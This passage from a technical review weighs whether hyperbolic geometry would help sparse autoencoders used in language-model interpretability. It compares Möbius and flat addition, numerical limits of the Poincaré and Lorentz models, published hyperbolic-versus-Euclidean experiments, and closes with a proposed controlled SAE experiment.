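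Applying a penalty of this kind directly to atoms could make collisions worse. Suppose a parent's point is 5 units from the centre and its child's is 7 units out. For the two points to be within 3 units of each other, the angle between them has to be about 1 degree or less. The maps preserve angles, so the two atoms would have a cosine of at least 0.9998. By the usual measures they would be duplicates, which is the problem the hyperbolic dictionary was meant to fix. Giving each latent a point unconnected to its atom's direction would avoid this, but then the atoms themselves would not be hyperbolic.

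### A hyperbolic code mapped back to flat space

Another option is to put the code in hyperbolic space and return to flat space before decoding. In the simplest version, the encoder computes u = exp₀(z) and the decoder starts from log₀(u). This changes nothing, because the two maps cancel and the decoder receives exactly z.

Something therefore has to happen between the maps. One could select the atoms by a hyperbolic measure:

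1. Map the activation into the ball: p = exp₀(x).
2. Score p against each atom's point pⱼ, for example by hyperbolic distance, and keep the k best matches.
3. Compute a latent zⱼ for each selected atom and set the others to zero.
4. Map the atoms back and add them: x̂ = z₁log₀(p₁) + … + zₘlog₀(pₘ).

This construction is also meant for explanation. Its last step uses an ordinary flat dictionary whose atoms are the vectors log₀(pⱼ), so the curvature affects only which atoms the SAE selects and how strongly it activates them. The change in selection might still matter, since single-pass encoders often select the wrong atoms, but there is no obvious reason for hyperbolic distance to select better ones when the activation is a flat sum.

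Dictionary learning on curved spaces has a longer history for data that already lie on such spaces. *Dictionary Learning and Sparse Coding on Statistical Manifolds* (2018) explains that these spaces have no global origin, so the usual approach works in the tangent space at each data point and requires the weights to sum to one. Without this constraint, a code of all zeros would fit the data point perfectly, because the point is the origin of its own tangent space. In an SAE, the same constraint would mean that raising one latent forces others down, even when they represent unrelated concepts.

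### Atoms combined inside hyperbolic space

A fully hyperbolic dictionary would also combine its atoms in the ball. Ordinary addition fails there, because (0.8, 0) + (0, 0.8) has length 1.13 and lies outside. The standard replacement is Möbius addition:

p ⊕ q = [(1 + 2p·q + ‖q‖²)p + (1 − ‖p‖²)q] / (1 + 2p·q + ‖p‖²‖q‖²)

The result always stays inside the ball. Close to the centre the squared terms almost vanish, which leaves p + q. The forward pass would then be

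p = (z₁ ⊗ p₁) ⊕ (z₂ ⊗ p₂) ⊕ …, x̂ = log₀(p),

where z ⊗ p multiplies a point's distance from the centre by z.

The order of addition changes the result. Take A = (0.5, 0) and B = (0, 0.5). Their inner product is 0 and both squared lengths are 0.25, so

A ⊕ B = (1.25 · A + 0.75 · B)/1.0625 = (0.59, 0.35).

Swapping A and B swaps the coordinates. The table compares both orders with ordinary addition in the tangent space.

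| | Point in the ball | After the logarithmic map |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊕ B | (0.59, 0.35) | (0.72, 0.43) |
| B ⊕ A | (0.35, 0.59) | (0.43, 0.72) |
| Flat sum | (0.46, 0.46) | (0.55, 0.55) |

The two Möbius sums are equally far from the centre but point in directions 28 degrees apart. The hyperbolic distance between them is 1.19, which is greater than the distance from the centre to either A or B (1.10).

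This is a serious drawback for an interpretability tool. In a flat sum, removing an atom subtracts the same vector whatever else is active. If a later part of the network projects the activation onto a direction w, atom j contributes zⱼ(w · dⱼ) to the result, so a researcher can say how much each concept contributed. With Möbius addition, the first coordinate of the output is 0.72 if A comes first and 0.43 if it comes second, and the code {A, B} doesn't specify the order. A TopK SAE selects an unordered set of atoms, and 32 atoms can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. With three or more atoms, the grouping also matters, since (A ⊕ B) ⊕ C generally differs from A ⊕ (B ⊕ C).

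Researchers have proposed this kind of combination for a related method, residual quantization, which has a built-in order. It approximates a vector by the nearest entry (codeword) in one list, subtracts that codeword, approximates the remainder from a second list, and so on. A lion and a tiger might share their first codeword and differ in the second. The method resembles a matching-pursuit SAE with a separate dictionary for each step and no adjustable latents.

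*Hyperbolic Residual Quantization* (Piękos, Kayal and Karatzoglou, 2025) moves residual quantization into the Poincaré ball. The system maps x into the ball with exp₀, passes it through a hyperbolic encoder, picks codewords by hyperbolic distance and adds them with Möbius addition. A hyperbolic decoder and log₀ then return a Euclidean vector. The system subtracts each codeword on the right, which Colombo and Ayoughi show is inconsistent with how the codewords are later added.

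The example with A and B shows the inconsistency. Suppose the encoder outputs A ⊕ B and the first codeword is A, so B should remain.

- Subtracting A on the right leaves (0.24, 0.44) instead of (0, 0.5). Even if the second list contains exactly this point, adding it to A gives (0.71, 0.25) instead of the original (0.59, 0.35).
- Subtracting A on the left, as (−A) ⊕ (A ⊕ B), leaves exactly B.

Colombo and Ayoughi therefore subtract on the left and add from the inside out, as q₁ ⊕ (q₂ ⊕ (q₃ ⊕ …)). This recovers the encoder's output except for the residual left after the last step. The arithmetic is then consistent, but a codeword's effect still depends on its place in the sequence and on the other codewords. They also conclude that flat quantization remains preferable for pure compression, which is close to what an SAE's reconstruction loss rewards.

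A hyperbolic midpoint could avoid the order problem. *Group-Equivariant Poincaré Convolutional Networks* (Durrant, Baburajan and Leontidis, 2026) uses one to normalize the values in an image network. The midpoint is a weighted average, so order doesn't matter, but each point's share depends on the weights of all the others. To split and regroup vectors, the network maps them to the tangent space, rearranges them there and maps the result back. Adding an SAE's atoms in the tangent space would also make order irrelevant, and each atom's contribution would be independent of the others, but the result would be the same flat sum that the SAE already computes.

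### Why the extra volume need not add capacity

The map log₀ preserves directions, so atoms that are parallel in the ball remain parallel in activation space, and the coherence of the dictionary does not change. Hyperbolic space has exactly as many directions as flat space of the same dimension. The extra room for atoms described in the volume argument is therefore not the same as extra room in activation space.

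The logarithmic map removes almost all the space between neighbouring leaves of the ten-million-leaf taxonomy from the hyperbolic plane. The leaves lie 15 units from the centre, with about one unit between neighbours. The map turns them into flat vectors of length 7.5. Neighbouring vectors differ in direction by 0.0000006 radians, so their tips are about 0.000005 apart. To tell two neighbours apart, the rest of the network would have to read the activation to better than one part in a million. The hyperbolic layout is therefore of no use to a network with linear maps and ordinary amounts of noise.

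A more flexible decoder could spread neighbouring leaves out again. Piękos and colleagues place a hyperbolic network between the codewords and the output, and such a network can map nearby points to very different vectors. But an atom in that system no longer has a fixed direction in activation space, so a researcher could not add it to an activation or take an inner product to find out what later layers do with it. The extra capacity would be only in the decoder, because the language model stored its concepts before anyone trained an SAE on it.

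### Uses for hyperbolic distance outside the decoder

Even if all of this is true, hyperbolic distance could still be useful in an SAE's training objective. Kaushik and colleagues found that making the adaptor itself hyperbolic made training take 4.3 times as long for marginal gains at best, and they concluded that the benefit of hyperbolic geometry comes mainly from the training objective. However, their adaptor does not have to reconstruct anything, so a similar penalty might make an SAE less accurate.

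Hyperbolic distance could also assign children to parents. The forest of SAEs from Luo and colleagues links latents by the similarity of their encoder rows. Instead, each latent could have a separate point in a hyperbolic space of perhaps ten dimensions, and its parent would be the latent with the nearest point that is closer to the centre than its own. These points would serve only as an index, so they would not have to match the directions of the atoms. The WordNet reruns by Bansal and Benton showed that hyperbolic space has an advantage over flat space when there are so few dimensions.

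It is less clear whether hyperbolic points would beat a plain list of each latent's parent, which stores any tree exactly and takes far less memory. The main attraction of the points is that gradient descent can move a latent gradually from one branch to another, while in a list its parent changes in a single jump. No one appears to have tried this with an SAE.

Finally, hyperbolic space could help people read a finished dictionary. A browser could show any SAE's latents on a Poincaré disk, with broad concepts in the middle and narrow ones near the rim. This display needs a hierarchy with some depth, but almost all the linked latents that Grandien and colleagues found in an ordinary TopK SAE were in the top two levels.

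### Running out of digits

Rounding limits how far out a point can lie. In the Poincaré ball, a point whose gap to the edge is 10⁻ᵏ lies about 2.3k + 0.7 units from the centre. Double precision, the 64-bit format, rounds a point onto the edge if the gap is much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* that the ball can represent points correctly only up to a radius of about 38.

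Gradient descent stops moving points at about half the largest distance from the origin that the coordinates can represent, so the outer half is of little use for learning. Near the edge, each step changes the coordinates by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the point and the edge. At a distance of 19, the gap is 10⁻⁸ and a typical step is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is lost to rounding. A much larger learning rate would compensate there but would make training unstable elsewhere.

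The main alternative is the Lorentz model, which gives each point an extra coordinate x₀ and has no edge. The coordinates satisfy

x₀² = 1 + x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²,

and x₀ equals cosh r at a distance r from the centre. At r = 19, x₀² is about 10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears in rounding, so a computer can no longer check whether a point lies in the space at all. Mishne and colleagues call this a soft limit, because the other coordinates remain usable. Gradients also shrink more slowly than in the ball. Their own remedy is to store the tangent vector and map it into hyperbolic space when needed, which removes the limit on representation and trains about as well as the Lorentz model. In other words, the most stable way they found to store a hyperbolic point is as a flat vector.

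SAE training often uses fewer than 64 bits, which tightens the limits. *hyperbolix* (2026), which presents a software library for hyperbolic networks, tests how accurately vectors are recovered after the exponential map followed by the logarithmic map in 32-bit precision. In two older libraries, the Poincaré version breaks down at a distance of about 6.8 from the centre. In *hyperbolix* it works until about 14.5 because the safety margin at the edge is narrower. The library's Lorentz version still works at 20, the largest distance tested, while one of the older libraries has errors of about 2% even very close to the centre. The choice of software can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. *sHGCN* (2025) reports that with 16 bits, the Lorentz model's exponential map sends every vector longer than 5 to the boundary.

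Activations can easily exceed all these limits. If the 4,096 entries of a vector have a standard deviation of 1, its length is about 64. One could divide every activation by a constant, which is equivalent to making the space less curved. Kaushik and colleagues instead shorten every vector longer than 5 to length 5 before mapping it. If most activations are longer than that, they all end up equally far from the centre, so distance from the centre, which should encode depth in the hierarchy, carries almost no information.

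### Too close to the centre

Shrinking the vectors too much causes the opposite problem, since any small patch of hyperbolic space is almost flat. Kaushik and colleagues call this norm collapse. The table shows the effect for two points at right angles as seen from the centre. In a tree, the distance between them would equal the length of the route through the centre.

| Distance of each point from the centre | Flat distance between them | Hyperbolic distance | Route through the centre |
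|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.34 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.07 | 9.31 | 10 |

Kaushik and colleagues treat everything within 0.44 of the centre as flat, using the tolerance they suggest. An SAE atom of length 1 maps to a point 1 or 2 units from the centre, depending on how the map scales lengths, so at the usual settings its distances to other atoms would be much closer to flat distances than to tree distances. To gain much from the curvature, a designer would have to lengthen the atoms while staying within the numerical limits.

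A vector of d independent entries with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, so vectors with fewer entries tend to be shorter. With σ = 0.05, vectors with fewer than 79 entries fall inside the flat region on average. Norm collapse is therefore more likely in a small index of parents and children than in a full-width dictionary, and scaling the points up fixes it.

What they call volume collapse is a shortage of room in hyperbolic space itself. If the points have to stay within a radius R and K groups have to be separated by a margin ε, their formula for a curvature of −1 requires at least

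1 + ln K / (ln sinh R − ln sinh ε)

dimensions, with the fraction rounded up. For ten million groups, a radius of 5 and a margin of 1, this gives five dimensions. Kaushik and colleagues add that the geometry becomes effectively Euclidean below the threshold. That does not follow, because curvature does not depend on the number of groups, but the threshold does show that hyperbolic space can also become crowded once rounding limits its radius. An activation space with thousands of dimensions is far above it in any case.

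### Faster Lorentz networks

Some practical obstacles are shrinking. *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (van der Klis, Chávez Torres and colleagues, 2026) identifies a basic flaw in the layers that most Lorentz networks use. Such a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, treats the result as x₁ to xₙ, and computes x₀ from them. The output's distance from the centre then grows only with the logarithm of the weights. Placing a point h levels deep therefore takes weights on the order of eʰ. It also takes on the order of eʰ training steps, because each step changes the weights by a limited amount. In an existing image network with such layers, the outputs stayed at roughly the same distance from the centre until a normalization step at the very end moved them from 0.5 to 9.

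For each output, their replacement computes the distance from the input to a learned hyperbolic plane. The number of steps then grows in proportion to h. Each plane's learned offset from the centre replaces the encoder's b. *sHGCN* had argued that adding such an offset is not well defined in the Lorentz model.

The new layer is also faster. The table gives running times as multiples of those for an ordinary flat network.

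| | Training an 18-layer image network | One layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| New Lorentz layer | 4.2 | 1.06 |
| Earlier Lorentz layer | 12.3 | 1.26 |
| Poincaré layer | 35.2 | 1.94 |

The second column measures use after training, and at that size the matrix multiplication takes most of the time in all of them. An SAE encoder is mostly one very large matrix multiplication, so computing time may no longer be a strong argument against a hyperbolic encoder.

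How differently such an encoder would behave is another matter. In the new layer, the score for latent j depends on

sinh r · (vⱼ · x/‖x‖) − cosh r · cⱼ,

where r is the distance of the mapped activation from the centre, and vⱼ and cⱼ are learned. The layer's final formula only ever increases with this quantity, so it does not affect which scores are largest. If all activations have the same length, sinh r and cosh r are constants and the expression is an inner product plus an offset. A TopK encoder built this way would then select exactly the same latents as an ordinary flat encoder with suitable weights. Any difference in selection has to come from variation in the lengths of the activations.

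## Experiments that compare hyperbolic and Euclidean representations

No one seems to have published a hyperbolic SAE, so there is no direct comparison with a Euclidean one of the same width and sparsity. The evidence on whether curvature would help comes instead from other systems that researchers have trained in both geometries, some of which learn something close to a dictionary. HypLoRA (Yang et al.) and HELM (He et al.) are less informative because they change the language model itself and learn no dictionary.

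### Reconstruction and hierarchy scores

Among these systems, residual quantization is the most similar to an SAE, since it also reconstructs a vector from learned codewords. Colombo and Ayoughi compared three versions of it: a Euclidean version, a plain hyperbolic version modelled on that of Piękos and colleagues, and their own corrected hyperbolic version. Within each task, all three used the same encoder and decoder design, number of codewords and training schedule. The table gives some of the results.

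| | Euclidean | Plain hyperbolic | Corrected hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, MNIST (× 10⁻³) | 0.477 | 0.600 | 0.647 |
| Reconstruction error, CIFAR-100 (× 10⁻³) | 1.077 | 1.280 | 1.360 |
| Agreement with CIFAR-100's class groups | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.087 |
| WordNet links recovered | 75.9% | 83.4% | 81.9% |
| Next purchase among ten recommendations | 5.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% |

On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), the hyperbolic versions have 19% to 36% more reconstruction error than the Euclidean one. In a test on recorded speech, where each vector is a sum of up to 12 codewords, the Euclidean version also gives the best sound quality at every bitrate. These results are discouraging for a hyperbolic SAE.

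The hierarchy scores favour hyperbolic space, but less clearly than the table suggests. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups, which training never uses. Colombo and Ayoughi averaged the codes for each class, clustered the averages into 20 groups and compared these groups with the true ones. Random groups would score about 0 and a perfect match would score 1. The corrected hyperbolic version scores 0.087, which is 81% higher than the Euclidean version but still close to random. The published scores also don't include any measure of variation between training runs.

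The WordNet task is to predict a noun's broader terms, and a prediction counts as correct if the right term is among the ten best guesses. A simple method that chains known links together, without a learned model, reaches about 80%. The Euclidean version scores below that, and the two hyperbolic versions score slightly above it. With eight dimensions instead of 16, the corrected version drops to 78.7% and the plain version to 62.3%.

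The Euclidean version may also be poorly tuned. All three versions used the same learning rate on WordNet, whereas Bansal and Benton tuned the rate separately for each geometry and got Euclidean embeddings to perform as well as hyperbolic ones. Identical settings isolate the effect of the geometry only if they suit both geometries.

The gains do not seem to require accurate hyperbolic arithmetic. In the shopping test, the plain version's codewords add up to a point far from the encoder's output, with a mean squared hyperbolic distance of 45, compared with 0.03 for the corrected version. The two versions still recommend products equally well, which is possible because the recommender uses only each product's list of codewords, not the codewords' positions in space.

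### Unused codewords and shared codes

The closest counterpart to dead latents in quantizers is codebook collapse, in which training ends up using only a few codewords. Colombo and Ayoughi track collapse indirectly with a uniqueness ratio. The ratio falls when several items receive the same complete code, so it also measures collisions.

| Uniqueness ratio | Euclidean | Plain hyperbolic | Corrected hyperbolic |
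|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.960 | 0.870 | 0.971 |
| WordNet nouns | not given | 0.888 | 0.967 |

For products, collisions are more common in plain hyperbolic space than in Euclidean space. Correcting how the hyperbolic version adds codewords and passes gradients back to the encoder brings the collision ratio back to about the Euclidean level. The two hyperbolic versions have the same curvature and differ only in these corrections, so these matter more here than the choice of geometry.

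A shortage of codes doesn't explain the collisions either. Each noun receives one codeword from each of four lists of 128, so there are 128⁴, or about 268 million, possible codes for 82,115 nouns. If every noun received a random code, only about 13 pairs of nouns would share one.

In the speech test, hyperbolic space itself caused a form of collapse. Long vectors end up at the edge of the ball, where gradients vanish, and all the hyperbolic versions collapsed until Colombo and Ayoughi added two safeguards. One rescales the encoder's output to keep a typical remainder halfway to the edge, and the other randomly omits later codewords during training. The codewords in this test have at most 128 entries, while language-model activations have thousands, so a hyperbolic SAE would need a similar safeguard.

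### Painting styles in 2 to 64 dimensions

The volume argument predicts that hyperbolic space helps most in low dimensions. *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (Flo and Grossmann, 2026) offers the most systematic test of this, using 81,446 WikiArt paintings in 27 styles. A small network converts each painting's CLIP features into a point, and each style has its own learned point, called a prototype. The closer a painting's point is to a prototype, the more likely the model is to assign the painting that style.

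An extra loss term pulls the prototypes towards the layout of a family tree of styles, which Flo and Grossmann built by hand from art-history references. It is λ times the average, over all pairs of styles, of

(Dᵢⱼ/D̄ − Tᵢⱼ/T̄)²,

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two prototypes, Tᵢⱼ is the number of links between the two styles in the tree, and D̄ and T̄ are the averages of these numbers. Dividing by the averages means that only the proportions of the layout matter.

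Their main measure, sibling recall, reflects how often styles with the same parent in the tree turn up among a painting's five nearest neighbours.

| Dimensions | Euclidean | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.221 | about 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.195 |
| 64 | 0.142 | about 0.19 |

The hyperbolic advantage persists in 64 dimensions. The Euclidean model does best in two dimensions and worst in 64, where all 27 prototypes could be mutually perpendicular. This is the opposite of what the volume argument predicts, since Euclidean space has more room in higher dimensions. Flo and Grossmann suggest that the Euclidean model uses the extra dimensions to spread the styles apart for classification, which makes it represent the tree less well. The cause would then be a conflict between classifying the styles and representing the tree, rather than a shortage of space.

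Better classification could lower sibling recall even more directly. If a model separates the styles well, most of a painting's neighbours belong to its own style, which leaves fewer places for siblings. The published scores fit this explanation:

| | Correct style | Sibling recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best Euclidean model | 65.9% | 0.136 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw CLIP features | 63.5% | 0.160 |
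| Best hyperbolic model | 60.6% | 0.188 |

Part of the hyperbolic model's lead may come from its being a worse classifier, unless the measure excludes neighbours of the painting's own style. Comparing the two geometries at equal accuracy would show how much of the lead comes from this.

The hyperbolic model also had a tuning advantage, because Flo and Grossmann used the best of four curvatures for each dimension and training run, while the Euclidean model had no corresponding setting. They report an average lead of 8.7 percentage points, which is inconsistent with their results by dimension, where the gap is never much above 5. The hyperbolic model still leads when they replace the hand-built tree with trees derived from the features of CLIP or DINOv2, another vision model.

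Flo and Grossmann find that neither geometry reliably reproduces the whole tree better than the other. Across all dimensions, the rank correlation between prototype distances and tree distances does not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.68), and average distortion slightly favours Euclidean space. Hyperbolic space has the higher correlation from four dimensions up when the tree is derived from CLIP, but Euclidean space does when it is derived from DINOv2.

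The hyperbolic model does not seem to fit the tree with any less loss of classification accuracy than the Euclidean model, although they had expected it to. At the strongest setting, λ = 3, both models reach a correlation of about 0.7, but accuracy falls to 46.9% in the Euclidean model and 37.4% in the hyperbolic one.

### Hyperbolic models that become almost flat

Embedding pictures and captions together is one of the most popular uses of hyperbolic space. The models are designed to place general descriptions near the centre and specific pictures farther out. Most of the network is ordinary, and curvature enters only through the exponential map at the end. In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether that last step matters. They trained four such models, MERU, HyCoCLIP, ARGENT and PHyCLIP, on about three million captioned images.

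PHyCLIP is especially relevant to concepts with two parents. It replaces one 512-dimensional space with 64 hyperbolic spaces of eight dimensions each and averages the distances across them. In principle, a tennis racket could be placed under "tennis" in one space and under "racket" in another. The low dimension of each space should also favour hyperbolic geometry.

All four models learn their curvature, −c, starting from c = 1 with a lower limit of 0.1 on c. In every model, c fell to that limit within the first tenth of training. It did so in all 64 spaces of PHyCLIP, even though PHyCLIP's training rule pulls c towards 1. At c = 0.1, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are only 0.8% farther apart than in flat space.

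Byrman and colleagues then removed the exponential map from the trained models and measured distances in flat space. Average classification accuracy changed by at most 0.09 percentage points, and average scores for matching pictures with captions by at most 0.23. They repeated this with the public MERU and HyCoCLIP models, which were trained on far more data, and again found no effect.

Curvature could still have helped during training, so Byrman and colleagues trained a flat (Euclidean) copy of each hyperbolic model from scratch, in two sizes, with the same losses and settings. The flat copies had higher average accuracy in six of eight comparisons and matched pictures with captions better in seven. On measures of how close wrong answers were to the correct ones in WordNet's hierarchy, the flat copies did better in 30 comparisons, worse in nine and equally well in one. The margins are small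 and each model had only one training run, so Byrman and colleagues treat the two geometries as equal. Tuning is unlikely to have favoured the flat copies, because they used settings designed for the hyperbolic models.

The losses in these models explicitly reward hierarchy, yet flat space satisfied them just as well. Byrman and colleagues still think that better training methods could make real use of curvature. They also report that Kim and colleagues independently found such models to be nearly Euclidean. A hyperbolic SAE with a learnable curvature could also end up nearly Euclidean, which would make it an ordinary SAE with a decoder that needs more compute.

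### Cones for general concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of named concepts and classifies it from those scores alone. Like an SAE, it is easier to interpret when few concepts are active. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) built one on HyCoCLIP, with lists of up to 2,950 concepts, mostly written by a language model.

Such models usually score a concept by its cosine similarity with the image. Uyterlinde and colleagues give each concept a cone that opens away from the centre, and a concept is active if the image lies inside its cone or close enough to it. The activation is

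a = max(0, η − φ/ω),

where φ is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image, ω is the angle from the axis to the cone's side, and η controls how strict the test is. The angle ω depends on the concept's length ‖p‖:

ω = arcsin(2K/(√c · ‖p‖)).

With the paper's values, K = 0.04 and c = 0.1, ω is about 70 degrees for a concept vector of length 0.27 and about 30 degrees for one of length 0.5. Short vectors stand for general concepts, so "animal" can have a wide cone that contains the narrower cone of "dog".

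The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a limited number of active concepts. Both rows use the same HyCoCLIP embeddings.

| Active concepts | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 40.6% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| Cones | 17.9% | 34.6% | 44.2% | 52.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |

Cones help a lot when the number of active concepts is limited to a few, but hardly at all when there is no limit. They also make the active concepts more consistent. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, a parent is active in 84% of the cases where its child is active with cones, compared with 44% with cosine similarity. At the strictest value of η, the figures are 17% and 5%.

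These large gains concern the kind of sparse, hierarchical description that interpretability researchers want from SAEs. But the table compares two activation rules in the same space, not two geometries. Byrman and colleagues use cones in flat space with ω = arcsin(R/‖p‖), which gives exactly the same angles if R is 0.253. HyCoCLIP is also one of the models whose exponential map makes no practical difference. Flat cones would therefore probably work about as well, although neither team has tried them in a concept bottleneck.

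Two further comparisons suggest that training is the main cause. With 50 active concepts on SUN397, cones reach 69.9% accuracy on HyCoCLIP but only 51.1% on MERU. Both models are hyperbolic, but only HyCoCLIP's training includes pairs of broader and narrower phrases. Uyterlinde and colleagues also tested a Euclidean version of CLIP with hierarchical training and 20 times as much data. Across two datasets and four values of η, the Euclidean and hyperbolic models were each more consistent in four of the eight cases, and the hyperbolic model was more consistent at the strictest value on both datasets. They acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effect of geometry from that of the activation rule.

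### A decisive experiment with SAEs

A direct test needs an SAE whose curvature can be reduced to zero without changing anything else. Möbius addition allows this because, for a curvature of −c, its formula multiplies every inner product and squared length by c. At c = 0 these terms vanish, the sum becomes p + q, and the exponential and logarithmic maps leave every vector unchanged. The same program is therefore an ordinary SAE at c = 0 and a hyperbolic one at c = 1. Adding the atoms in order of latent value, largest first, gives each code a single output. All versions would share a linear encoder, the TopK rule and the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

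The experimenter could train versions with c fixed at 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and another that learns c. If the activations have an average length of 2 after rescaling, they lie about 4 units from the centre at c = 1 and 0.4 units at c = 0.01, in units scaled to the curvature. At 4 units the effect of curvature is strong and 32-bit arithmetic still works, while at 0.4 units the space is almost flat. If curvature helps, the benefit should grow as c rises from 0.01 to 1.

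The first experiments should use synthetic activations, because their true atoms are known. One set would combine the atoms by ordinary addition and another by Möbius addition. The hyperbolic SAE should do better than the Euclidean one on the second set. If it does not, its training is at fault, and a failure on real activations would be weak evidence against hyperbolic geometry. These experiments could also include the tests for crowding described earlier, which vary the number of dimensions and make specific concepts as frequent as general ones.

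The second stage would use 2,304-dimensional activations from a language model such as Gemma 2-2B. Suitable widths are 16,384, 131,072 and about a million atoms, with k at 32, 64 and 128. An SAE at the largest width has nearly 5 billion weights and would take a lot of compute to train, but the claim is about very large dictionaries, so the trend with width matters more than the result at any one size. Each version should get the same number of trials to find its best learning rate, followed by at least three training runs.

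Several controls would help to identify the cause of any improvement:

- **A spherical SAE.** With a small negative value of c, such as −0.1, the same addition formula describes a sphere, which has less room than flat space. If the sphere helps too, extra room is not the reason.
- **A flat SAE with a more flexible decoder.** A flat decoder that rescales each atom according to its place in the order would show whether the hyperbolic decoder's flexibility alone explains a gain.
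- **Flat SAEs designed for hierarchy.** These include Matryoshka SAEs and the expert SAE from Muchane and colleagues. Another is the matching-pursuit SAE that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests on handwritten digits, whose reconstruction is guaranteed to improve with each atom it selects.

Experiments should count dead latents over about a billion tokens to avoid including rare ones. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would fire about 80 times in that sample. Reconstruction error should include the damage to the language model's predictions when the SAE's output replaces the activation, since directions with little variance can still affect those predictions. An atom in a hyperbolic dictionary has no fixed direction in activation space, so its cosine with another atom is a poor measure of collisions. A fairer measure would remove each latent in turn, average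 the resulting change in the output and compare those averages. If any version's loss uses a known hierarchy, the hierarchy scores should cover only links that training did not use.

The two sides predict different results:

| Test | If lack of room causes the faults | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the width at fixed k | Hyperbolic SAE has fewer dead latents and collisions, and its lead grows | No consistent lead |
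| Reconstruction error at the largest width | Lower in the hyperbolic SAE | The same or higher |
| Reduce the dimensions of the synthetic data | Hyperbolic lead grows sharply | Little change |
| Make specific concepts as frequent as general ones | Flat SAE still has most of its collisions | Most of them disappear |
| Replace hyperbolic space with a sphere | More faults than in flat space | No clear pattern |
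| Let the SAE learn c | c stays well above zero | c falls towards zero |

The quantizer results suggest that a hyperbolic SAE might score better on hierarchy than a Euclidean one but have worse reconstructions and about as many dead latents. The important comparison would then be with Euclidean SAEs designed for hierarchy, because a hyperbolic SAE would be worth the extra resources only if it also outperformed those.
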